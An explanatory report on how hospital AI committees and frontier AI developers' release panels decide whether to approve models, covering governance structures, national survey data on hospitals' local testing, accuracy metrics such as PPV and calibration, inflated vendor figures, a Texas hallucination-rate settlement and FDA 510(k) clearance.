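# What evidence AI review panels rely on when they approve a model

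## Who approves AI models, and how their evidence is measured

An AI review panel is the committee or small group of named officials that decides whether an institution may use or release an AI model. Hospitals use these panels to vet software that, for example, predicts which patients will get worse overnight. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have panels too, usually a few executives with an advisory group. Panel members mostly read evidence that other people have prepared, so to decide well, they need to know who prepared it and what its figures mean.

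### Hospital committees

A hospital committee mostly judges models that vendors sell to the hospital, though some large hospitals also build their own. For *AI Governance in Health Systems*, Parker, Economou and Silcox convened a working group of six American health systems and interviewed several more. Some committees could only recommend, while others could veto a model. Sometimes whoever held the budget for the tool made the final decision, and sometimes the committee, a larger governance body or the hospital's executives did. If a committee recommends against a model that executives badly want, the executives may ask it to find ways of reducing the risks, which in practice turns the refusal into an approval with conditions. A committee may also recommend a pilot and reassess the model afterwards.

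Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* allows the committee to endorse or defer a model, but not to refuse it outright. An endorsement requires a unanimous vote of the voting members present, who must represent at least six of the nine voting departments. It allows the model's sponsors to request IT staff and money. For new requests, the committee first decides whether the hospital should build the model and run it in the background. After six months, it decides whether the model belongs in clinical work. The first approval is therefore provisional and does not commit doctors to acting on the model's output.

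Committees can also withdraw a model. In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) counted ten deployments, two retirements and one refusal across nine applications at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system. The refused model had performed too poorly to go live. One of the retired models had worked well. It predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that managers could call in extra doctors, but the hospital no longer needed it after raising its everyday staffing. People at UW Health compiled this tally themselves, and a single refusal is too few to show how strict the committee was.

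Some models reach patients without any committee's approval. Liao and colleagues acknowledged that their committee could miss AI inside a larger product that the vendor does not market as an algorithm. Parker and colleagues heard of a similar gap when software already in use gains AI features through an upgrade.

### Officials at frontier developers

At a frontier developer, the people who approve a model work for the company that built it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which reads reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release the model, and can make that decision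 without the group. The board can reverse it. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, an assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, urged OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. OpenAI refers readers to the older *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides, but it is rewriting that document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the rewrite followed a model, Astra, coming close to the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. Public release is the last of several steps, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November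 2026, has separate safeguards for research, for use inside the company and for outside release.

Anthropic gives the decision to two people under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and decide the development and release plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. The assessment needs the approval of the board and the trust only when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that the company's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models pose anyway.

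At Google DeepMind the lines are harder to trace, and the Future of Life Institute asked the company to establish clear decision-making authority.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This gives the company less control over the evidence, but does not by itself move the release decision outside the company.

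### Who bears the harm of a wrong yes

When a hospital approves a bad model, patients with missed conditions may go untreated, and false alarms may lead to unnecessary tests. Liao and colleagues hold that the health system is ultimately accountable for safe deployment. Parker and colleagues quote Robert Califf, who warned as head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, that hospitals would end up "holding the bag on liability". Hospitals therefore have their own reason to doubt a vendor's figures.

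A frontier developer has less reason to doubt its own figures. It earns the revenue from a release, but much of the harm could fall on people who have never used the model. The severe harms OpenAI plans for include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer has reason to be cautious because of lawsuits, regulators and its reputation, but it can release the model without a buyer's committee agreeing.

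Hospitals have the best record of how approval works in practice. They have standing committees with written rules, and their patient records show who later developed a condition, so researchers can check predictions against outcomes. Failures of hospital models have also been published. The most notable involved a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of hospitals were using before outsiders tested it.

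The comparison between hospital AI and frontier AI works well for the question of who produced the evidence, but much less well for the arithmetic of true and false alarms. A sepsis model makes one kind of prediction, and doctors usually learn within days whether it was right. A frontier model does almost anything its users ask, and its worst possible harms may have no past cases to count. Developers are also still working out what a full safety case would look like, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the safety case an "aspirational north star".

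### Kinds of evidence, by distance from the seller

The evidence that can reach a hospital panel runs from the seller's own statements to results among the hospital's own patients.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Question for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor claim | The vendor, in sales material or a presentation | How accurate does the seller report the model to be? |
| Model card, a short standard document on a model's purpose, construction, testing and known limits | Usually the vendor | What is the model for, and on which patients did the vendor build and test it? |
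| Regulatory clearance | A government agency, largely from material that the vendor submits | May the vendor legally sell the model for this use? |
| Published external validation | Researchers, using data from places that had no part in building the model | Does the accuracy hold up elsewhere? |
| Local validation | The hospital, using its own data | Is the model accurate for this hospital's patients? |
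| Silent evaluation | The hospital, running the model on live cases while staff cannot see the output | Does the model work on live data, before it can affect anyone? |
| Measured benefit in use | The hospital or researchers, comparing care with and without the model | Do patients do better because staff have it? |

Independence is only one part of quality. A panel can learn more from a vendor's careful study of 50 hospitals than from a hospital's hasty test on 40 patients. People outside the vendor can have an interest in the tool too. Its internal champion wants it, and Parker and colleagues found that a committee may get its information from that champion. The rows also cover different things. A model can be accurate on live data without helping patients, if doctors already know what it tells them.

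How much of the evidence in the table a panel reviews depends partly on its staff. Parker and colleagues found that some governance teams had one to three people. These teams sometimes focused on the performance the developer reported, and looked at local performance through qualitative pilots or reviews after launch. The UW Health committee, by contrast, requires a test on the hospital's own data for both bought and home-built models. However, Liao and colleagues report that the committee does not necessarily oversee AI inside an FDA-approved device if the hospital cannot modify the model and its performance is already well characterised.

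Some of the table's distinctions don't apply to frontier developers, which both sell and review their own models. Their internal tests are no more independent than a vendor's claims, however careful the testers are. Outside evaluators can provide some of the missing independence if they have enough access and are free to publish what they find.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose that a hospital tries a model on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition that the model is meant to detect. The prevalence, the share of patients with the condition, is 5%. The model gives each patient a score, here an estimated risk from 0% to 100%. The hospital must choose an alert threshold, the score at which the software notifies staff. With the threshold at 15%, the invented results are these:

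| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (40 of 135, or about 30%). A nurse who answers these alerts will therefore find that about seven in ten are false alarms, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity seem high.

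Accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, is nearly useless here. This model is right about 895 of the 1,000 patients (89.5%). A program that never raised an alert would be right about 950 (95%) but would miss every case.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 2%, the same model might catch 45 of the 50 cases but raise 228 false alarms instead of 95. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, but specificity would fall to 76% and PPV to about 16%. The better setting depends on how harmful a missed case is and how many alerts the staff can handle. This is a good reason to look at the alarm rate alongside the statistical measures, as Liao and colleagues report that the UW Health committee does.

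AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, with ties counted as half. In the example there are 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. If the patient with the condition has the higher score in 42,750 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

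Calibration is the match between the risks that a model predicts and the rates that actually occur. Suppose the model predicts a 20% risk for 100 of the patients. If about 20 of them have the condition, the model is well calibrated at that level, but if only 10 do, it overstates their risk twofold. This kind of error does not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but move many patients below the 15% threshold. Calibration can also drift after launch, and Liao and colleagues single it out for monitoring because patients' absolute risk may change over time.

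### Why PPV falls when a condition is rarer

PPV follows from three numbers:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The first product is the share of all patients who set off a true alert. The second, (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence), is the share who set off a false one. In the example, they are 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.040 and 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the PPV is 0.040 ÷ (0.040 + 0.095), or about 0.30.

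If the same model runs at the same threshold in hospitals where the condition is more or less common, its sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 90%.

| Prevalence | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 0.90 |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.90 |

Two in three alerts are correct when 20% of patients have the condition, but when only 1% have it, staff answer about 13 alerts for each true case. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it measures how often a patient with the condition scores higher than a patient without it, which doesn't depend on how many patients are in each group.

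The table assumes that the model scores both groups of patients as it did before. Hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are and how staff record data, so sensitivity, specificity and AUROC may shift too. Even if only prevalence changes, a hospital cannot work out from an AUROC how many false alarms its nurses will face. It needs the threshold, the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold, and the prevalence among its own patients, which a vendor cannot measure by testing the model on other hospitals' patients.

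## What hospital panels say they check

A hospital has to test a model on its own patients to learn how many false alarms it will raise. Nearly all the national evidence on how often American hospitals do this is self-reported and comes from one questionnaire. Interviews with people who work on or with the panels add some detail and suggest that "evaluated" can mean very different amounts of work.

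### The national survey

The American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade body, sends hospitals a questionnaire on information technology each year. It asks the chief executive to pass the questionnaire to whoever knows most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. Since 2023 the questionnaire has included questions on predictive models, which are software that estimates, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or of missing an appointment. Among non-federal general hospitals, 58% responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and outside any multi-hospital system. Analysts correct for this by giving extra weight to similar hospitals that did respond, but they cannot correct this way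 for things the AHA does not record, such as how seriously a hospital takes the oversight of AI.

Paige Nong and colleagues published the 2023 results in *Health Affairs*. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models connected to their electronic health record, the software in which staff document care, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had evaluated them for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms for patients of one race.

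In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to survey answers that ONC, the US health department's office for health IT, analysed in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (September 2025). Of these hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after putting them into use. Eighty per cent of these hospitals had models from the company that supplied their health record system, 52% had models from another vendor, and 50% had built some themselves.

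Most of the difference between the 61% for 2023 and the 82% comes from which hospitals were counted. ONC's own 2023 figure for hospitals that tested most or all of their models is 63%, so the 61% appears to cover only that group. The 82% also includes hospitals that tested just a few. The share testing at least some models for accuracy rose only from 80% to 82%. The share testing most or all of them rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The progress that year seems to have come mainly from hospitals testing more of their models.

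### Why the published percentages differ

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analyzed the same 2024 answers in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* and reported lower figures than ONC. They found that 65.6% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated most or all of them for accuracy, against ONC's 71%, and 52.9% had done so for bias, against 57%. Huang and colleagues came within a percentage point of ONC on both. Everson, Nong and Richwine's figures differ from ONC's because the two teams divided by different totals. The teams are unlikely to disagree about the facts, since two of the three researchers also worked on ONC's brief.

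The effect is easiest to see with adoption. In Everson and colleagues' data, 68.5% of 2,174 hospitals used predictive models connected to the health record. ONC left out hospitals that skipped the question or answered "don't know", which reduced the total to 2,080. About 1,490 hospitals make up 68.5% of the first total and 72% of the second, close to the 71% that ONC published. (Both teams weighted their percentages, so the match is only approximate.)

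The evaluation figures differ for much the same reason. ONC calculated its percentages from 1,587 hospitals, excluding those that gave no answer on evaluation. Everson and colleagues used 1,752 hospitals, including some whose models ran outside the health record, and sorted each into "most or all" or "none, few, or some". These two groups add up to 100%, so a hospital that answered "don't know" was presumably counted in the second. Roughly 1,130 hospitals make up 71% of the smaller total and 64% of the larger, so the different totals account for nearly all of the gap.

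About 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" on accuracy and 21% on bias. ONC seems to have kept these hospitals in its totals for evaluation, since the 82% that tested models for accuracy and the 15% that didn't know leave a plausible 3% that tested none. Excluding the "don't know" answers would raise the share testing most or all models for accuracy from 71% to about 84% (71 out of 85). The same survey can therefore yield 66%, 71% or 84%, depending on which hospitals the analyst counts.

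At about one in seven hospitals with predictive models, the person who was supposed to know most about the hospital's IT answered "don't know" when asked whether anyone had checked the models' accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that in 2024, 16.8% of hospitals were unsure who had built their models, up from 1.0% a year earlier.

Everson and colleagues also counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) each hospital applied to most or all of its models. They found that 46.7% of hospitals applied all three to that extent and 32.6% applied none to that extent. In their discussion they write that almost a third of hospitals followed none of these practices, which is stronger than the data allow. The 32.6% would include a hospital that tested two of its five models for accuracy and, it seems, one whose respondent did not know.

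### What counts as "evaluated"

The AHA asks what share of a hospital's predictive models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". It gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy measures. It sets no minimum number of patients, and it does not ask when the test took place or what result would have been good enough. A hospital that ran each model silently for six months and compared its output with thousands of outcomes could truthfully answer "all models", and so could a hospital that looked through 30 patient charts for each model a year after launch.

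The words "or health system" also allow a chain of 20 hospitals to test a model at its main teaching hospital and report it as evaluated at all 20. At a small rural hospital in the chain, the condition may be much rarer and the PPV lower. ONC reports that in 2024, 83% of for-profit hospitals had evaluated most or all models for accuracy, and the same share had done so for bias. In 2023, both figures were 85%. The figures may match because a few head offices answered for all their hospitals, though ONC does not say whether they did.

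The question also covers only models that a hospital already has, so it leaves out any that a hospital tested and rejected. A hospital that finds a model poor but keeps using it still counts as having evaluated it. The survey therefore cannot show how often a test changed a decision, or which kind of evidence changed it.

Nong and her co-authors acknowledged, according to MedTech Dive, that excitement about AI and concern about bias could have led hospitals to overstate their use or evaluation of it. None of these analyses compares hospitals' answers with their test reports or committee papers. Each hospital has a single respondent, who may not sit on the panel. A chief information officer, for example, may well know that a committee exists without knowing what it reviews. In ONC's analysis, 66% of hospitals named a committee or task force as accountable for evaluating predictive models,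 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one.

The American Hospital Association (AHA) has since begun to ask about evidence more directly. The *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asked hospitals to report the share of their AI tools for which they had information on development, testing and intended use, and the share for which staff using the tool could see that information. A later AHA questionnaire (2026) again asks how many tools the hospital has such information for. An answer would show that the hospital had the information, but not that a panel relied on it.

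The 2025 survey's results on evaluation have not yet appeared. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used the survey to measure adoption and did not report on evaluation. The 2024 figures therefore appear to be the newest national ones on testing, and the tools have changed since then. The share of hospitals with generative AI (software that writes text, such as visit notes) in the health record rose from about 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Sensitivity and specificity suit a sepsis alert, but they are of little use for judging whether a drafted note is complete.

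### Which hospitals test least

ONC also broke the 2024 answers down by type of hospital. These are the shares that had evaluated most or all of their predictive models:

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
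| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Uses the market-leading records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another records vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The largest gap is between hospitals that belong to a system and independent ones, though the categories overlap and ONC did not separate their effects here. That gap grew between 2023 and 2024, as the share testing most or all models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system hospitals and fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones. Some of the gap may come from the question's wording, which lets a system hospital count tests that its parent ran elsewhere. Independent hospitals are also much less likely to use predictive models (37% against 86%), so they make up only about one in six of the hospitals that do.

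Staff and money explain part of the pattern. Nong and her co-authors found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally. Among hospitals using predictive models in 2024, 55% of those in health systems had built some themselves, compared with 23% of independent hospitals. A hospital that cannot build a model has to buy one, and it often lacks the staff to check it.

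Black Book Research, a market-research company, surveyed 182 hospital leaders in autumn 2025, according to a summary by the healthcare research firm Advisory Board (2025). Small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budget on AI governance, and large health systems 6.8%. Four in five leaders said it was hard to verify vendors' claims without formal governance. A commercial survey of this size is only a rough guide, but the difference in money must be wider than the percentages suggest, because small hospitals have smaller budgets.

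### How panels reach a decision

Interviews can add to survey counts of hospitals by showing what people do when a model comes before them. The largest interview study, *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Kim, Boag and colleagues, 2023), is now several years old. It draws on interviews with 89 professionals between April 2022 and January 2023. Seventy of them worked at the project's partner organisations, mostly large health systems such as Duke, Kaiser Permanente and Mayo Clinic.

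Before buying a model, these organisations read the published studies. They checked whether the model was equally accurate for different groups of patients, whether anyone had validated it on patients like theirs, and whether it would fit their IT and daily work. They often struggled to get this information because vendors did not have it or would not share it. Many interviewees also said a silent evaluation was needed first.

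They gave more practical reasons for abandoning a model. Organisations dropped models that were no longer valuable, too expensive, impossible to implement or incompatible with other systems, or that had failed in a pilot. Only a failed pilot necessarily involves testing the model in use. Interviewees complained that they had no standard way to make the decision, and that the people evaluating algorithms were typically business administrators who knew too little about patient care. Some purchases bypassed central review because a clinical leader already had a connection to the vendor. Kim and colleagues describe hospitals before generative AI became widespread. Their partners had joined a project on governing AI well, so the average hospital of that time probably did less.

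The variation persisted two years later. For *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed 22 people from 15 institutions in the United States and the United Kingdom between March 2024 and March 2025. Most were radiologists, radiation oncologists and researchers. One American participant said that their committee was "mostly not in the business of" rejecting things. It preferred to send a proposal back for better documentation or a stronger justification, partly for fear that colleagues would bypass a committee that refused too forcefully. The same participant thought that committees elsewhere did turn away tools they did not expect to be useful. Other participants described several rounds of thresholds that a tool had to pass.

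The evidence these panels saw varied just as much. Some hospitals ran a tool in the background before launch. A radiologist at a non-academic American hospital said that they trusted vendors to report performance because they lacked resources, and would have preferred an independent body to do it. A British radiologist described procurement rules under which the hospital asks vendors for evidence and scores what they send, but has no real way to try each tool on local data. Several participants said that manufacturers were reluctant to offer trial periods. Interviews with 22 volunteers cannot establish how common any of these arrangements is. All but one of the American participants worked at academic medical centres, which usually have better resources, so reliance on vendors' figures is probably more widespread than the interviews suggest.

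In a more recent survey, "evaluating" an AI tool covered several kinds of check. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (August 2026) presented the results of the survey, in which the Pittsburgh health system and the firm KLAS Research questioned 25 health-system executives. Twenty-three of the 25 (92 per cent) said that they evaluated other companies' AI tools before deployment. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, a trade-press account of the results, some ran formal test cases with the vendor and required managers to sign off. Others ran a limited pilot or compared the tool's output with a person's work on the same task.

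Only 11 of the 25 had a data platform or other environment in which they could test such tools, so at least 12 of the 23 that evaluate tools do so without one. Some executives said that AI embedded in a vendor's platform was difficult to validate. This matters because four in five hospitals with predictive models get some from their records vendor. The sample is small, and UPMC has an interest in the finding because it promotes its own AI testing platform on the same page. The most common uses were documentation and billing, so the answers are weaker evidence about tools that predict illness.

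### One approval route, step by step

UCI Health, an academic medical centre in California, has a fairly demanding process, which its chief medical information officer, Deepti Pandita, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?*. Campus researchers and clinicians can both submit proposals. Every proposal first goes through a procurement review, in which the vendor fills in a long questionnaire on data privacy, the algorithm's transparency and potential bias. The answers are the vendor's own statements, and a questionnaire provides only limited evidence of accuracy.

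Data scientists, AI researchers and IT staff then examine the answers together. Many smaller hospitals would find this step the hardest to copy, since it takes people who can tell a good answer from one that is only well worded. If the proposal passes, it goes to the AI Governance Committee, which Pandita leads. The chief medical officer, the chief nursing executive, compliance officers, lawyers and operational leaders all take part. According to Pandita, everyone who will be responsible for using, maintaining or governing the tool is included.

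UCI Health also runs what Pandita calls a "second pass" on algorithms built into the health record system, to verify their safety and transparency. This helps close the gap UW Health acknowledged with AI inside larger products. After approval, UCI Health monitors tools for bias, reliability and falling performance.

Pandita says much more about who reads the evidence than about what the evidence must show. Pandita gives no minimum sensitivity or PPV, does not say whether every purchased model is tested on UCI patients before the committee votes, and mentions no proposal that failed. The account also comes from one official, who runs the process it describes.

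It may be unusual for a panel to include nursing leaders. *Environment Scan of Generative AI Infrastructure for Clinical and Translational Science* surveyed 36 American research centres, 21 of which also answered for an affiliated hospital, and found that senior leaders were involved in decisions on generative AI at 94.4% of them. Nurses were significantly less involved than senior leaders or IT staff, although they are often the ones who must act on a model's alerts.

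### Refusals and approval rates

Very little evidence exists on how often panels reject proposals. UW Health's tally, which includes one refusal, is a rare published count. A brief search found no study of hospital AI committees' minutes and no committee that regularly publishes how many proposals it receives and what share it approves.

Researchers have written far more about how panels ought to work than about how they do work. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, reviewed 19 frameworks for governing AI in health care. Eighteen called for validation or evaluation, but only six came from primary studies. The reviewers also scored each framework from 1 to 7 on how well it covered the practical side of using it, such as resources and likely obstacles. Seventeen scored 3 or less. One of the two exceptions was the framework by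 Liao and colleagues, which came with UW Health's count of real decisions.

Committees that review medical research show that such records can be kept. *The role of institutional ethics committees in Austria* covers one university's ethics committee from 2018 to 2023. The committee received 520 applications and held 64 meetings, and 414 of 467 complete applications (89%) passed its formal review. At the first evaluation, only about 2% of votes were an outright yes and about 68% were a preliminary yes, so the 89% alone might make the committee seem less demanding than it was.

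It would be hard to judge a hospital AI committee from an 89% approval rate alone. The committee might approve proposals with little scrutiny, or it might send most of them back for more evidence before approving them. At a hospital like UCI Health, the procurement review could also stop weak proposals before the committee saw them. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how many proposals reached each stage and why each one was stopped or changed.

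## Reading vendor claims, regulatory clearances and model cards

*S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2023) gives some of this information for UC Davis Health, an academic health system in California, along with the questions that its committee asks about each proposal. The committee started work in March 2021 and had evaluated 20 models by the time the paper was written. It approved 14, some only on condition that a pilot succeeded. It stopped reviewing one proposal because the people who needed to support it did not agree, and it withdrew another model over doubts about the fairness of its inputs. The paper does not explain what happened to the rest, and it mentions no model that failed for poor accuracy.

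The committee asked the health system's own data scientists and statisticians to look more closely at 11 of the 14 models it approved. So even with a good checklist, it usually found that the submitted documents left questions unanswered.

The checklist has two parts. The first, S.M.A.R.T., covers whether the hospital has a use for the model, who supports it, and how staff will tell the model's effect apart from other changes. Proposals that pass move on to S.A.F.E., which stands for safety, accuracy, fairness and evidence. The left-hand column below lists the main S.A.F.E. questions in shortened form. The other two columns, which are not part of the UC Davis framework, show where a first answer usually comes from and what a reviewer could ask next.

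| UC Davis question | Usual source of a first answer | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Is the intended use on-label or off-label? | FDA documents | Does the cleared use cover our patients and our purpose? |
| Did the vendor train and test the model on patients similar enough to ours? | Model card | How common was the condition among the test patients, and how common is it here? |
| Did the vendor use the right accuracy measures? | Sales material or model card | At which threshold, and how many alerts a day would that mean here? |
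| Is the calibration acceptable? | Model card | Of the patients given a 20% risk, what share had the condition? |
| Does the model do at least as well as existing methods? | Published study | What exactly did the study compare it with? |
| Is it fair to vulnerable groups, in both accuracy and calibration? | Model card | How many true cases did the vendor have in each group? |
| Has the FDA cleared it, and by which route? | FDA database | What tests did the vendor submit? |
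| Do studies after launch support what the vendor told the FDA? | Medical journals | Who ran those studies, and who paid? |

The framework sets no minimum sensitivity or PPV. The committee has to decide whether a model is "acceptably accurate relative to the degree of risk". This is sensible, since a missed appointment matters far less than a missed case of sepsis, but it means two committees could read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions.

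### Vendor claims

A submission often opens with the vendor's own presentation and a headline figure such as "93% sensitivity". On its own, the figure shows only that the vendor once obtained that result on some group of patients. The vendor chose the group, defined what counted as a case, decided whom to leave out and set the alert threshold. Any of these choices can change the figure even if the model stays the same.

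Take again the invented trial of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition. With the threshold at 15%, the model flags 40 of the 50 and raises 95 false alarms. A vendor could describe the model in any of these ways:

| What the vendor reports on | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Only the 850 patients with complete records | 90% | 93% | 38% |
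| All patients, but counting only those with a billing code as cases | 93% | 89% | 21% |
| A test set of 500 patients with the condition and 500 without | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| All 1,000 patients, with the threshold at 2% | 90% | 76% | 16% |

The second row leaves out 150 patients whose records lack some lab results. Suppose these patients include ten true cases, only four of which the model caught, and 35 of the false alarms. Without them, the model has caught 36 of 40 cases. Researchers may have good reasons to exclude incomplete records, but a hospital still has to care for those patients. They may well be the newest arrivals, whose test results have not come back yet.

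In the third row, a patient counts as a case only if they left hospital with a billing code for the condition. Suppose that only 30 of the 50 patients did, and that the model had flagged 28 of them. Sensitivity rises to 93%. However, 12 alerts that were correct now count as false alarms because those patients have no code, and the PPV drops to 21%. A vendor that quotes only the sensitivity makes the model look better than it did under the earlier definition.

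In the fourth row, half of the test patients have the condition. Researchers build balanced sets like this because cases are otherwise scarce, and the design does not distort sensitivity or specificity. But PPV depends on prevalence, so a hospital where 5% of patients have the condition would see a PPV of 30% instead of 89%.

The last row has a lower threshold. A vendor could take the 90% sensitivity from it, take the 90% specificity from the first row, and print the two side by side. Both figures would be accurate, but no hospital could get both at the same threshold.

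A model's apparent accuracy can also come from inputs that already reveal the answer, a problem called label leakage. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used public set of medical images in which 80% of the patients with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, already had a chest tube in place to treat it. Software that recognised only chest tubes would find 80% of the cases in that set, but it would miss every untreated patient, and those are the patients a doctor needs help with. A vendor can therefore report an excellent headline figure without being dishonest.

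Several of these problems arose with the figures that Epic, a large American health records vendor, gave for its sepsis model. Outside researchers later failed to reproduce those figures. Published governance frameworks offer limited help because, as Hussein and colleagues found, they pay less attention to evaluating outside products than to developing and monitoring models.

A reviewer can avoid many of these problems by asking for counts instead of percentages. The vendor should be able to supply the numbers of true alerts, false alerts, missed cases and correct non-alerts, along with its definition of a case, the number of patients it excluded and the reasons for excluding them. Anyone on the panel can then calculate the sensitivity, specificity and PPV. It also helps to ask how long before diagnosis the alerts came, because even a correct alert is of little use if it arrives after treatment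 has begun.

### The Pieces settlement

Error rates for generative AI are harder to interpret because vendors have no common definition of a single error. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries and other documents from patients' records. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations (incorrect or misleading outputs) below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" ones below one in 100,000. The two limits are identical, since 0.001% is one in 100,000.

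Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have broken the state's consumer-protection law. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that at least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. Paxton announced a settlement in September 2024 and called it the first of its kind. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must either clearly disclose what its accuracy metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them.

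Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, that the agreement concerned only that rate, and that the attorney general's press release had misrepresented the agreement. The company also noted that it had not agreed to a financial settlement. The agreement runs for five years, although Pieces said the attorney general could end it after one.

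The settlement does not establish how often the software was wrong, but its disclosure terms address the right problem, because a hospital cannot interpret the company's severe error rate until it knows what the company counted. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate applied to whole summaries, fewer than 54 of them would contain a severe error. If it applied to single statements, and each summary contained 20, fewer than 1,080 statements would be severe errors.

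Supporting a rate this low would also take a great deal of checking. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so reviewers who find no severe errors in n summaries can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

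A vendor can save labour by checking outputs with software instead of people, but the reported error rate then depends on how many errors the software misses. If the software catches only half of them, the true rate is twice the reported one. So when a vendor reports a very low error rate, a panel should ask how many outputs people checked, how they chose those outputs, and which errors they counted as severe.

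### What FDA clearance proves

A vendor whose product is legally a medical device must go through the FDA before selling it. Most AI devices reach the American market by the 510(k) route, which requires the vendor to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the vendor must provide data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

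For software that reads scans, a vendor can often meet this standard by running the software on stored scans that radiologists have already labelled and reporting its sensitivity and specificity. The FDA can demand clinical data, but the 510(k) route does not generally require a trial, proof that patients do better, or a test at hospitals like the buyer's. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, by comparison with an older device, so a long chain of clearances can contain very little clinical evidence.

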